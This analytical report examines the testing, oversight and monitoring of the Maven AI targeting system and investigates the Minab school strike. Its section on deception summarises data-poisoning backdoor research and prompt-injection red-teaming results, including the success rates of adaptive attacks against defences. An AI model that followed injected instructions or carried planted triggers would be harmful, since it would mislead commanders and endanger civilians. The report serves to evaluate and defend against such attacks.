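In March 2026 the Army was still developing its standard course for Maven operators. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes eight hours of hands-on instruction meant to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster. Instructors from several organisations had spent a week in February learning to teach the system, and the Army's staff college planned to add it to the core course for mid-career officers. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible because it was fielding Maven so fast.

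Eight hours of training may be enough to learn how to operate the software, but the description mentions no practice with wrong outputs. The doctors in Qazi's trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and the false advice still misled them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a more promising method, letting some trainees experience failures of an automated aid during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail, though some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.

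A good course would lead each officer to approve a convincing false target in a simulator and then show them the record they overlooked. The course would also include a summary with a missing feed, a label copied into three reports and a recommendation that changes when the officer rewords the question. Officers also need regular practice at reading images unaided, or they will have no independent judgement to record before the label appears.

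Just Security found that most of the military AI bills introduced in the Senate in May and June 2026 require operators to understand a system's abilities and limits, but none describes what effective training should contain or how it should address automation bias. One of them, the WARP Act from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects operators' skills and performance. That study could show whether eight hours of training is enough.

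### Whether approval amounts to control

Admiral Cooper said on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET). In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) described Maven's tools as built to "amplify human judgment". Supporters add that human review involves more than the final click to approve a strike. *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, published by Global Security Review, notes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and Army doctrine makes the commander the final approval authority.

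Witnesses made the opposing case to Congress on 16 September, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't write legislation. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment as witnesses. In an earlier discussion, CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Feldstein had identified scale as the new feature of AI targeting in that war. In November the ICRC's president raised a similar concern at the UN Security Council, arguing that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026,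 *ICRC president*).

Both sides can be right about the facts, because a person may approve every strike and still have no realistic chance of noticing a mistaken one. Official policy doesn't resolve the dispute, because it leaves the quality of the approval largely undefined. A presidential memorandum on military AI calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it or how, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Just Security found that none of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control or states how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

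The share of nominations that officers approve doesn't show how carefully they review them. If only 1% of nominations are wrong, an excellent reviewer and one who hardly looks will both approve about 99%. More informative measures are how often officers open the underlying records, whether refusals hold when a senior commander is impatient, and whether the headquarters slows down when the queue grows. Evidence that refusals hold and the pace falls would support the Pentagon's account, while evidence that officers approve hard cases as quickly as easy ones would support the witnesses' account.

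A direct test would have trained officers review the same mix of sound and false nominations at 14 minutes each and at three minutes each, with false ones as rare as they are in operations. If officers caught nine in ten false nominations at both speeds and rejected few sound ones, there would be good reason to believe Cooper's assurance. If they caught nine in ten at the slower speed but only three in ten at the faster one, the witnesses would be right about any headquarters working at the faster pace. A low catch rate at both speeds would suggest that the evidence on the screen or the training was a bigger problem than time. The Pentagon could run this test in an exercise and publish the percentages without revealing any real targets.

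## Testing before use, including against deception

The experiment with 14-minute and three-minute reviews needs trained officers and a working system, so it belongs late in a test programme. Testers should check the parts separately first. Otherwise, if the officers approved a strike on the irrigation rig, testers could not easily tell whether the search had missed the patrol's report, the model had left it out, or the officers had skipped over it.

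### Four stages

| Stage | What testers measure | Example of a pass | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | Classifier errors, critical records the search finds, critical facts the model keeps, orders the order program refuses | Search finds 95% of critical records, and no order gets inside the safety distance | Whether the parts work together |
| Joined system | Answers to questions about recorded data, with some feeds late or switched off | Every dead feed triggers a warning, and every observation time survives | What officers do with the answers |
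| Staff and system under time pressure | False nominations caught, sound ones rejected, minutes taken | Staff with the system make fewer errors than staff without it, at the busiest planned pace | How often very rare errors occur |
| Limited use, with advice recorded but not acted on | How the advice compares with what analysts later establish | Error rates stay within the limits from the earlier stages | How the advice would have changed decisions |

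These pass marks are only examples. The commander who will rely on the system should agree the real ones in writing before testing begins, because people tend to accept disappointing results when a delivery date is close.

Testers can check the joined system by replaying a past day whose events are now known. They might hold back an image from 06:10 until 07:30, switch off the ground radar, and send the same detection through two headquarters. To pass, the system must show the image's original time, warn that the radar is off, and show that the two reports come from one source.

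In limited use, the assistant works on live data, but the staff who decide on strikes don't see its advice. Its misses are hard to find at this stage. The earlier classifier, for example, flagged 585 of 10,000 objects and missed 10 threats. If analysts check only the flagged objects, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. If they also check 500 of the other 9,415 at random, they will find an average of about 0.5 missed threats. Analysts can measure misses with much less work by testing the assistant on recorded cases with known answers.

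An early failure is useful if it happens in a trial. The 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well", but two years later the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. The two researchers now recommend putting such tools into command centres during real operations to learn from using them, and paying for evaluation teams at the combatant commands. Recording the tools' advice without acting on it would provide some of that experience at much lower risk.

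### Why a model's score says little about decisions

A supplier's benchmark usually covers only the model, but critical facts can also be lost in the search and when officers read the summary. Suppose the search finds 70% of the critical records, the model includes 90% of the critical facts it receives, and hurried officers take in 80% of those they read. If the losses are independent, about half of the critical facts reach the decision (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50). A model that included 95% would raise this to only 53%, while a search that found 90% would raise it to 65%.

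CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 54 benchmarking studies linked to language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, but argues that the Pentagon needs many more built around military tasks. O’Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, finds that companies and universities test language models less rigorously than defence testing requires. The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 03 Toolkits and Frameworks* says that developers typically train and test military models on a few curated datasets, without considering the people who will use the models.

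In March 2026 the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies asked companies to build a common test system, MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a system that would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, simulate failing networks and run automated attacks. Its benchmarks must also be hard for suppliers to game. The announcement, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), requires tests to show whether teams of people and AI do better than either alone. That standard is demanding, since such teams fell short of it on average in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. By the time of the request, Maven's language model had already been used in the first days of the Iran campaign.

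### How many clean trials are enough

A supplier may report that its system had no failures in 300 trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is large, this chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 trials.

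| Clean trials | Failure rate they support | Errors this still allows at 5,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Under 1% | Up to 50 a day |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Up to 5 a day |
| 30,000 | Under 0.01% | Up to 1 every two days |

With a single error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs roughly 475 trials to support a claim of an error rate under 1%. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new system and should restart the count.

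The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred images might show only 30 vehicles, each photographed ten times. If the classifier gets all ten pictures of a vehicle right or all ten wrong, the tester has only 30 trials, which are enough to support an error rate of "under 10%" but not "under 1%". Similarly, 300 error-free trials in summer don't establish the error rate in snow. A tester who wants to support "under 1%" separately in five kinds of terrain needs 300 error-free trials in each, or 1,500 altogether.

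A system can pass a test by luck even when the test is designed for 95% confidence. One that fails exactly 1% of the time will complete 300 trials without an error about once in 20 attempts. If a headquarters tested a different model of that quality every month, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would pass within a year.

Engineers can often test a system under a few conditions and assume that it will perform similarly between them. For example, a bridge that can carry 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes can also carry 15. Department of Defense guidance warns that machine learning has no theory to justify this assumption. A classifier that works in light rain and heavy rain could fail in moderate rain, so testers have to test it in moderate rain too.

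A clean result may also mean that the test was too easy. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, advises that testers who find no negative evidence at all "probably haven't looked hard enough". It therefore makes sense to keep two sets of cases, hard ones chosen to find faults and others drawn at random from expected operations to estimate how often faults will occur. Mixing the two would give a failure rate that doesn't reflect real conditions.

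Some rates would take too long to measure in trials with people. Thirty thousand reviews at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five officers. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, accepts that AI can bring safety risks that are difficult to quantify, and says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation". In practice, such mitigation means protection in the surrounding system, such as the order program's no-strike check.

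### Decoys, false tracks and tampered data

The 3/*n* rule applies to failures that occur by chance. An enemy will look for the 1% of cases that fool the system and repeat them, so a low error rate in ordinary tests is little evidence that the system can resist deception.

In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden decoys of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The best defence against decoys is to compare readings from sensors that measure different things. A wooden launcher may look right from above but give off no heat when it has supposedly just been driven, or leave no wheel marks. An enemy can add both, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive. Testers should include decoys in the trials and report those results separately, because a classifier that accepts every decoy as real could still score well on average across all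 objects.

A false track can be created without a physical object. In June 2021 public ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Ships broadcast their own positions, and the public network generally accepts what it receives. A command centre should treat such a report as unverified until radar, a camera or a person confirms it. To test an assistant, staff can give it a recorded false track and check whether it notes that only one source supports the track.

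Tampering can happen before or after a system enters service. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents in the training text could make a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which suggests that adding more clean text gives little protection. These models were small and nonsense is easy to notice, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could plant a subtler fault in a leading model.

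Once a system is in use, an intruder might change a clinic's recorded location on the no-strike list. A digital signature can reveal this because it is a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. It can't reveal a false entry made by someone with permission to edit the list. To catch that, staff need a second source and a log of changes. Testers can alter records in a copy of the system and count how many changes the checks detect.

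### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives the officer's question and the retrieved records as one stream of tokens. If a captured document or a social media post contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security engineers call this prompt injection. An attacker can attempt it without access to the command centre by writing the instruction into something the assistant will read.

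Models resist such instructions better than they used to, but not reliably. In a public competition described by Zou and colleagues in July 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Nearly every agent failed on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much more robust.

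Newer results show the same pattern. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks for the model's release in November 2025. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The model must therefore have consistently resisted some attacks, which is encouraging, and been repeatedly vulnerable to others.

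The success rate of attacks also depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attack succeeded when the model was writing code. When it operated a computer through the screen with extra safeguards, about one attempt in ten succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 57% of scenarios. Developers have replaced both models several times since, and the current ones may do considerably better. A buyer needs figures for the current model in the actual workflow, because the good result in coding wouldn't have predicted the result on the screen.

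Unlike these testers, an enemy can't see a classified system's replies and use them to improve the next attempt. But the enemy could practise on a commercial version of the same model, and repeating a social media post takes almost no effort.

Test teams should therefore let skilled attackers adapt to the defence, instead of running a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this in October 2025 with 12 published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. If all *n* attacks on a fixed list fail, testers can't conclude with 95% confidence that an enemy's attacks would succeed less than about 3/*n* of the time, because the enemy doesn't pick attacks from the list at random.

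The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. Designers can instead put a boundary around the model. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), one model plans the task using only the user's request. A separate model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and ordinary code controls where the information may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, slightly fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended system.

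This separation can stop a hidden instruction from moving a drone or changing a target record, but false text can still make a summary false. Source checks help because the software can mark a social media post as unverified and keep it from counting as confirmation. Comparing sensors also helps, since someone who posts that the barn is empty can't change a heat image that shows people inside. In the most informative test, testers assume that the attack has worked. They replace the model's output with the worst text they can write, then check which records, sensors and orders it can affect. With the permission limits described earlier, it should affect none of them without a person's approval.

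### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a compressed copy of the old one | All four stages, starting with the automated tests |
| New prompt | Summaries, recommendations and hidden instructions, with a staff trial if the answers look different |
| New data feed | Times, duplicates and lost connections, plus the calibration of any score that uses the feed |
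| New theatre | Classifier accuracy, base rate and thresholds, local decoys, and a period of recorded advice |

After a small change, testers need to check old abilities as well as new ones, because a prompt that improves the summaries may also make the assistant drop the word "possible". Engineers can automate most of this testing by running several thousand recorded cases overnight. Staff trials take weeks, and new models may be released before they finish. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael expected rivals to match Anthropic's leading models with new releases every month or two. It also reports that experienced users in five theatre commands tried OpenAI and Google models on a platform separate from Maven. Such trials can show which model people prefer, but they don't test how the model behaves with Maven's feeds, prompts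 and links to weapons.

Someone also has to be able to refuse the new version, ideally the commander who will answer for the strikes, advised by a tester who doesn't report to the developer or the programme manager. A refusal has little effect if the old model is about to be withdrawn, which is another reason to keep a tested spare.

Official incentives in the United States favour accepting new models. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) measures projects by how quickly they deploy, and lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, particularly if the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, but nobody can compare them with the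 risks of adopting a worse model until someone has tested both models.

### What the official rules require

The most detailed American rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), explicitly exclude generative AI, including language models, until test procedures mature. For the AI it does cover, which could include software that marks vehicles in images, the manual requires testers to evaluate the model within the complete system and with its users. Testers must keep some test data away from the developers, and their tests must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model. Programme managers must define in advance which changes will trigger new tests after the system enters service.

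The Pentagon's guidance for tests during development has the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output. It leaves generative AI to future editions. A separate toolkit for generative AI adds 33 tools and a guide to help project leaders decide whether the technology suits their task, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The CDAO intended the toolkit as a technical resource, which is weaker than a required test.

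The office behind the manual, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has also shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he called the eliminated functions redundant and an obstacle to rapid deployment. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

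Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse, but that safety might not suffer because the armed services still run the tests. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, saw the cuts as a signal for faster AI adoption without the checks in place since the 1980s. The best evidence so far is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO's figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because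 it merged some entries.

British policy is clearer about assistants. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers tools that develop courses of action. Teams must define the conditions in which a system may operate, then test it inside those conditions, at their limits and beyond them. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. When a system moves from development into use, a senior officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. The most serious risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

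JSP 936 has weak points too. It describes itself as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It excludes common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low, so a team could wrongly exempt an assistant that summarises intelligence. It also suggests that a system may be good enough if it performs at least as well overall as the existing method. That is sensible only if someone has measured the existing method, and even then a system could match it overall but do worse near villages.

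NATO's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in early 2023 and planned to finish it that year, but JSP 936 still described the standard as under development in November 2024. NATO's military command bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, and has not published an error rate for it.

Few relevant test results are public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers dozens of weapons but has no chapter on Maven, which became a permanent programme only after the period the report covers. The Pentagon has released no test results for the Agent Network either. The DOT&E report still shows why independent testing is worthwhile. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness DOT&E could assess that year, it judged only four fully effective. In ten of its 28 evaluations, it lacked the data for a full assessment.

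### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, where Pentagon policy separately requires lawyers to review new weapons.

Whether this covers an assistant is disputed. A narrow reading excludes it, because a program that summarises reports injures nobody and resembles a map or binoculars. Klonowska (2022) argues for a broader reading, in which states also review decision-support systems that shape how their forces fight. The broader reading fits Maven better than it fits a document search tool. Maven can rank a target, choose a weapon and pass the order to a launcher, so a force that relies on it has arguably adopted a new method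 of warfare. A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing such systems as a matter of policy.

The legal review would depend on test results, because a lawyer can't judge whether forces can use the system to tell fighters from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them, in which terrain, and how much time people have to check its output. The Red Cross's guide to these reviews calls for a new one when a modification changes what a weapon does. By the same reasoning, an assistant would need another review whenever a new model changes which objects it nominates, perhaps every month or two. Governments don't have to publish their reviews and rarely do, so outsiders usually can't tell whether one took place.

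## Monitoring in use and investigating a wrong strike

A system that passes every test can become unsafe within months, because staff get used to it, the enemy adapts and target records go out of date. Commanders therefore need measurements from daily use. After a wrong strike, investigators need to reconstruct what the officer saw, which they can do only if the software saved it at the time.

### What to record

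Suppose the officer approved the strike at the farm and the "launcher" turned out to be an irrigation rig.

| What the software should save | What investigators could then settle |
|---|---|
| The data the model received, with observation times | Did the search find the patrol's report? |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Had anyone changed the model that week? |
| The officer's question, word for word | Did the officer already call it "the launcher"? |
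| The full answer | Did it mention the families? |
| Every edit, with a name | Who deleted the word "possible"? |
| Records opened, and time from request to approval | Did the officer look at the 09:40 image? |
| Reasons given and warnings overridden | Did anyone knowingly use old data? |

The software should save copies of the records rather than links, because a link may lead to a version that someone corrected later. It should also save refusals and dismissed alerts so that investigators can study misses as well as false alarms.

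Investigators cannot rely on asking the model afterwards why it recommended the strike, because it would generate a new, plausible explanation that might have little to do with how it produced the original answer. Running the question again may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

The log would be easy to store. If each of 5,000 targets a day came with 50 megabytes of pictures and text, a year's log would take about 91 terabytes, which fits in a single rack of equipment. Controlling access is harder, since the log would combine secrets from many sources. Agents should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and someone outside the strike cell should hold a copy.

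### Warning signs and pauses

An approval rate near 100% is a reason to look more closely, but a change in one officer's habits is more informative. An officer who normally refuses 3% of nominations would approve 100 in a row by chance about 5% of the time, and 200 in a row about 0.2% of the time. In a team of 20 such officers, on average about one will approve their next 100 in a row by chance, so a run of 200 is a better threshold for an alarm.

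Average review times can hide very short reviews. If half the reviews take 26 minutes and half take two, the average is 14. A better measure is the share of approvals that took less time than an officer needs to open the images. Officers who know about the measure may leave a window open while they do something else, so the log should show which records they opened and for how long.

For target data, staff should track the age of the newest observation at the moment of approval. The date of the file's last review can be misleading, because a reviewer can make an old file look current by opening it and changing nothing. Staff should also count how often people override warnings about old data. One override may be justified, but if there are fifty in a day, people are probably dismissing the warnings routinely.

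The commander should decide in advance what each sign will trigger. Here are some possible rules:

| Sign | What pauses | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than anyone can open the images | That officer's approvals | Relief by another officer and a check of recent cases |
| Repeated overrides of old-data warnings | Strikes that rely on those records | New observations |
| A feed fails and no warning appears | Summaries that use the feed | A repair and a repeat of the test |
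| A strike hits the wrong object or a protected place | All pending targets that share the suspected fault | A fresh check of each target |

Pausing one function need not stop the rest. Staff can stop accepting the machine's target nominations but keep using the map and the searches, and defences against incoming missiles can continue under their own rules. But a real launcher may escape during a pause while staff recheck it. Someone outside the strike cell should be able to order a pause, since the people under pressure to produce targets are badly placed to do so.

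The last row is the most urgent. If the first wrong strike came from a seven-year-old image, staff can search the log for every other pending target with an image that old. They can do this within hours, before anyone has decided who was at fault.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

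The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Outside investigators have satellite pictures, missile fragments, a few statements from named officials and many leaks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post analysis of the pictures. Manson's June article for Bloomberg described an analyst's warning that was lost. On 7 July, CNN reported that database warnings had been ignored, and Xinhua (2026) summarised the article. Later that month, Cohen described what happened after the attack in a CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In September, Bloomberg published the inquiry's reported findings, which Chennamkulath (2026) set out in The New Indian Express in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

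| Date | Event | Kind of evidence | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base share one compound | Satellite image | Xinhua, citing CNN |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school gets its own entrances and a barrier separates it from the base | Satellite images | The Philadelphia Inquirer, Xinhua |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | Satellite image | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
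| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Anonymous sources | Manson |
| After 2019 | Staff review the site repeatedly and leave the database uncorrected | Anonymous sources | Manson |
| December 2025 | Many people appear to be playing in the yard | Satellite image | Xinhua, citing CNN |
| Before the war | Commanders bypass warnings that Iranian target data need updating | Three anonymous sources | Xinhua, citing CNN |
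| 28 February 2026 | At least two missiles hit the school | Witnesses, photographs, fragments | Airwars |
| By about 7 March | Two stages of damage review point to the United States | Anonymous sources | Cohen |
| April | The investigating officer gives a report to Central Command | Lawmakers and anonymous sources | Cohen |

Even the time of the attack is uncertain. An earlier analysis in Just Security put it between about 10:00 and 10:45 and counted three strikes on the compound. Witness accounts collected by Airwars put the first missile between 11:16 and 11:20, and one mother said the school had called her at 11:08. The later time also fits the first social media reports, which appeared shortly after 11:30. The missiles' launch records could settle the timing.

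Officials have said much less in public than in private. According to the Associated Press, the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to ProPublica, President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area beside the school. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but he did not accept responsibility and said the school was on an active IRGC base. By July Trump was telling Fox News that old intelligence might have been to blame.

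There is very strong evidence that the building had become a school and that an American missile hit it. Some other widely repeated conclusions are still inferences. No public document shows that the 2019 note would have stopped the strike if it had reached the target database, or exactly which records the approving officer read.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. The lowest comes from the Minab prosecutor, who in April lowered an earlier total of 168. According to Airwars, his count consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The UN's fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Amnesty International (2026) gave 168 in March, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cited Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175. Bloomberg reported almost 200 in June.

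Cohen reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The number 168 therefore appears both as the total and as the number of children. Someone may have mistaken the early total for the number of children and added the adults a second time. This is only a guess, but an assistant could easily pass on such an error when it merges reports. The toll also changed because many bodies were so badly damaged that relatives and doctors needed DNA tests or belongings to identify them. Airwars checked names against independent sources and gives a range of 157 to 168, which is the best-documented estimate.

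### What Maven contributed

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The word "recommended" doesn't show whether the ranking code, a vision program or a language model was involved, and each would need a different fix. A better vision program wouldn't help if Maven only ranked a database record, nor would a more careful language model if it never received the 2019 note. A log of the data Maven received and the text it produced could quickly show which was involved.

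The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators were then examining whether AI or other data-processing tools had contributed to the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, since policy required that, but he was giving an opinion, not evidence from the inquiry. He also did not address how carefully the person checked the recommendation.

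### Weighing the explanations

Old data is the best-supported explanation. Satellite pictures show that the site had changed, and several news organisations report that the database had not been updated. Their four articles may share anonymous sources, so they may not be independent of each other, but the pictures don't depend on any of those sources.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blame the analysts who build target lists for missing subtle changes in the imagery, and argue that AI would be unlikely to make this error. Bloomberg's later reporting weakens this argument, because at least one analyst did notice the changes and the organisation then failed to move the analyst's note from one computer system to another. A vision program might well recognise a playground,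 but only if someone gives it a recent picture. According to Manson, The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images.

Sources in CNN's July report said that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, staff first updated the targets that posed the most immediate danger, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Both the old target database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS, carried warnings that the Iranian records needed updating before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway for reasons of "expediency". The warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

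Updating the mobile launchers first was sensible. The separate decision to strike sites whose data nobody had updated is much harder to defend, because a naval base would still be there after someone took a new picture. The New York Times noted that Trump had made Iran's navy a top target, although the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data, had long concentrated on missiles and on other countries. Commanders' top targets therefore included some of the sites that analysts had watched least.

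The evidence against AI is less direct. Chennamkulath reports that the inquiry found heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, alongside old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives AI a larger role than the text does, which lists it as one of several contributing causes. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that staff can make much the same mistake without AI.

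But Maven's speed may have made old records more dangerous. Manson describes an effort from 2017 to update several thousand North Korean targets, which took more than a year. If analysts updated 3,000 in a year, or about eight a day, checking the 1,000 targets hit on the first day in Iran would have taken about four months at the same pace. Central Command had updated some of them beforehand, and modern tools may be faster. Still, if software prepares strikes much faster than people can update the records, the military will strike the well-checked targets first and then move on to the rest.

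Cuts to civilian-protection staff are the third reported cause. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. In an Associated Press report carried by TribLIVE, a man who had worked at the Pentagon said the cuts had ended work on updating no-strike lists. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied reports that the command had only one person on the civilian-protection mission, but did not say how many it had.

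The cuts can't have created the error, although a larger team might have found it in time. The school separated from the base about a decade before the strike, and the analyst's note dates from 2019, while Hegseth took office in 2025. The same former employee said that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there.

Together, the old record and the bypassed warnings are enough to explain the strike without any malfunction in Maven. Reliance on software and the loss of staff probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. How much each contributed will stay unclear unless the Pentagon releases the inquiry.

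### Checks that could have caught the error

| Failure | Barrier | How the barrier could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The record kept calling the school a military site | An expiry date that only a new observation can extend | Someone renews it from the old image |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | A link that suspends a target when any analyst disputes its identity | Analysts stop reading notes because there are too many |
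| Repeated reviews changed nothing | A form that requires the image date and the current use of each building | Reviewers copy the last entry |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | An order program that refuses expired records | A commander has the rule switched off |
| Maven recommended the site | The age of the data beside the recommendation, and a search for contrary evidence | The search covers only the target database |
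| Nobody stopped the strike that morning | A recent look at who is present, for any fixed target | Cloud or a shortage of drones |

The order program is probably the most valuable of these. Somebody had to find the analyst's note, but the warnings had already reached the people who could act on them. A warning is a weak safeguard if a hurried commander can dismiss it, and the Pentagon's own safety standard ranks warnings below changes in design. If commanders need to be able to override the program, they should have to do so one target at a time, under their own name and with a written reason.

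US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the data behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether anyone began formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip the step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Making vetting compulsory for fixed targets would add little burden, since staff usually have months to prepare them.

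Public information could have helped too, and a search for the address would have taken a few minutes. Reuters found that the school had an entry in a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of pupils. Its coloured walls were visible from space by 2018.

### After the strike

The military normally assesses damage in three stages. The first two establish whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target, and Cohen reports that staff finished both within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Three anonymous sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

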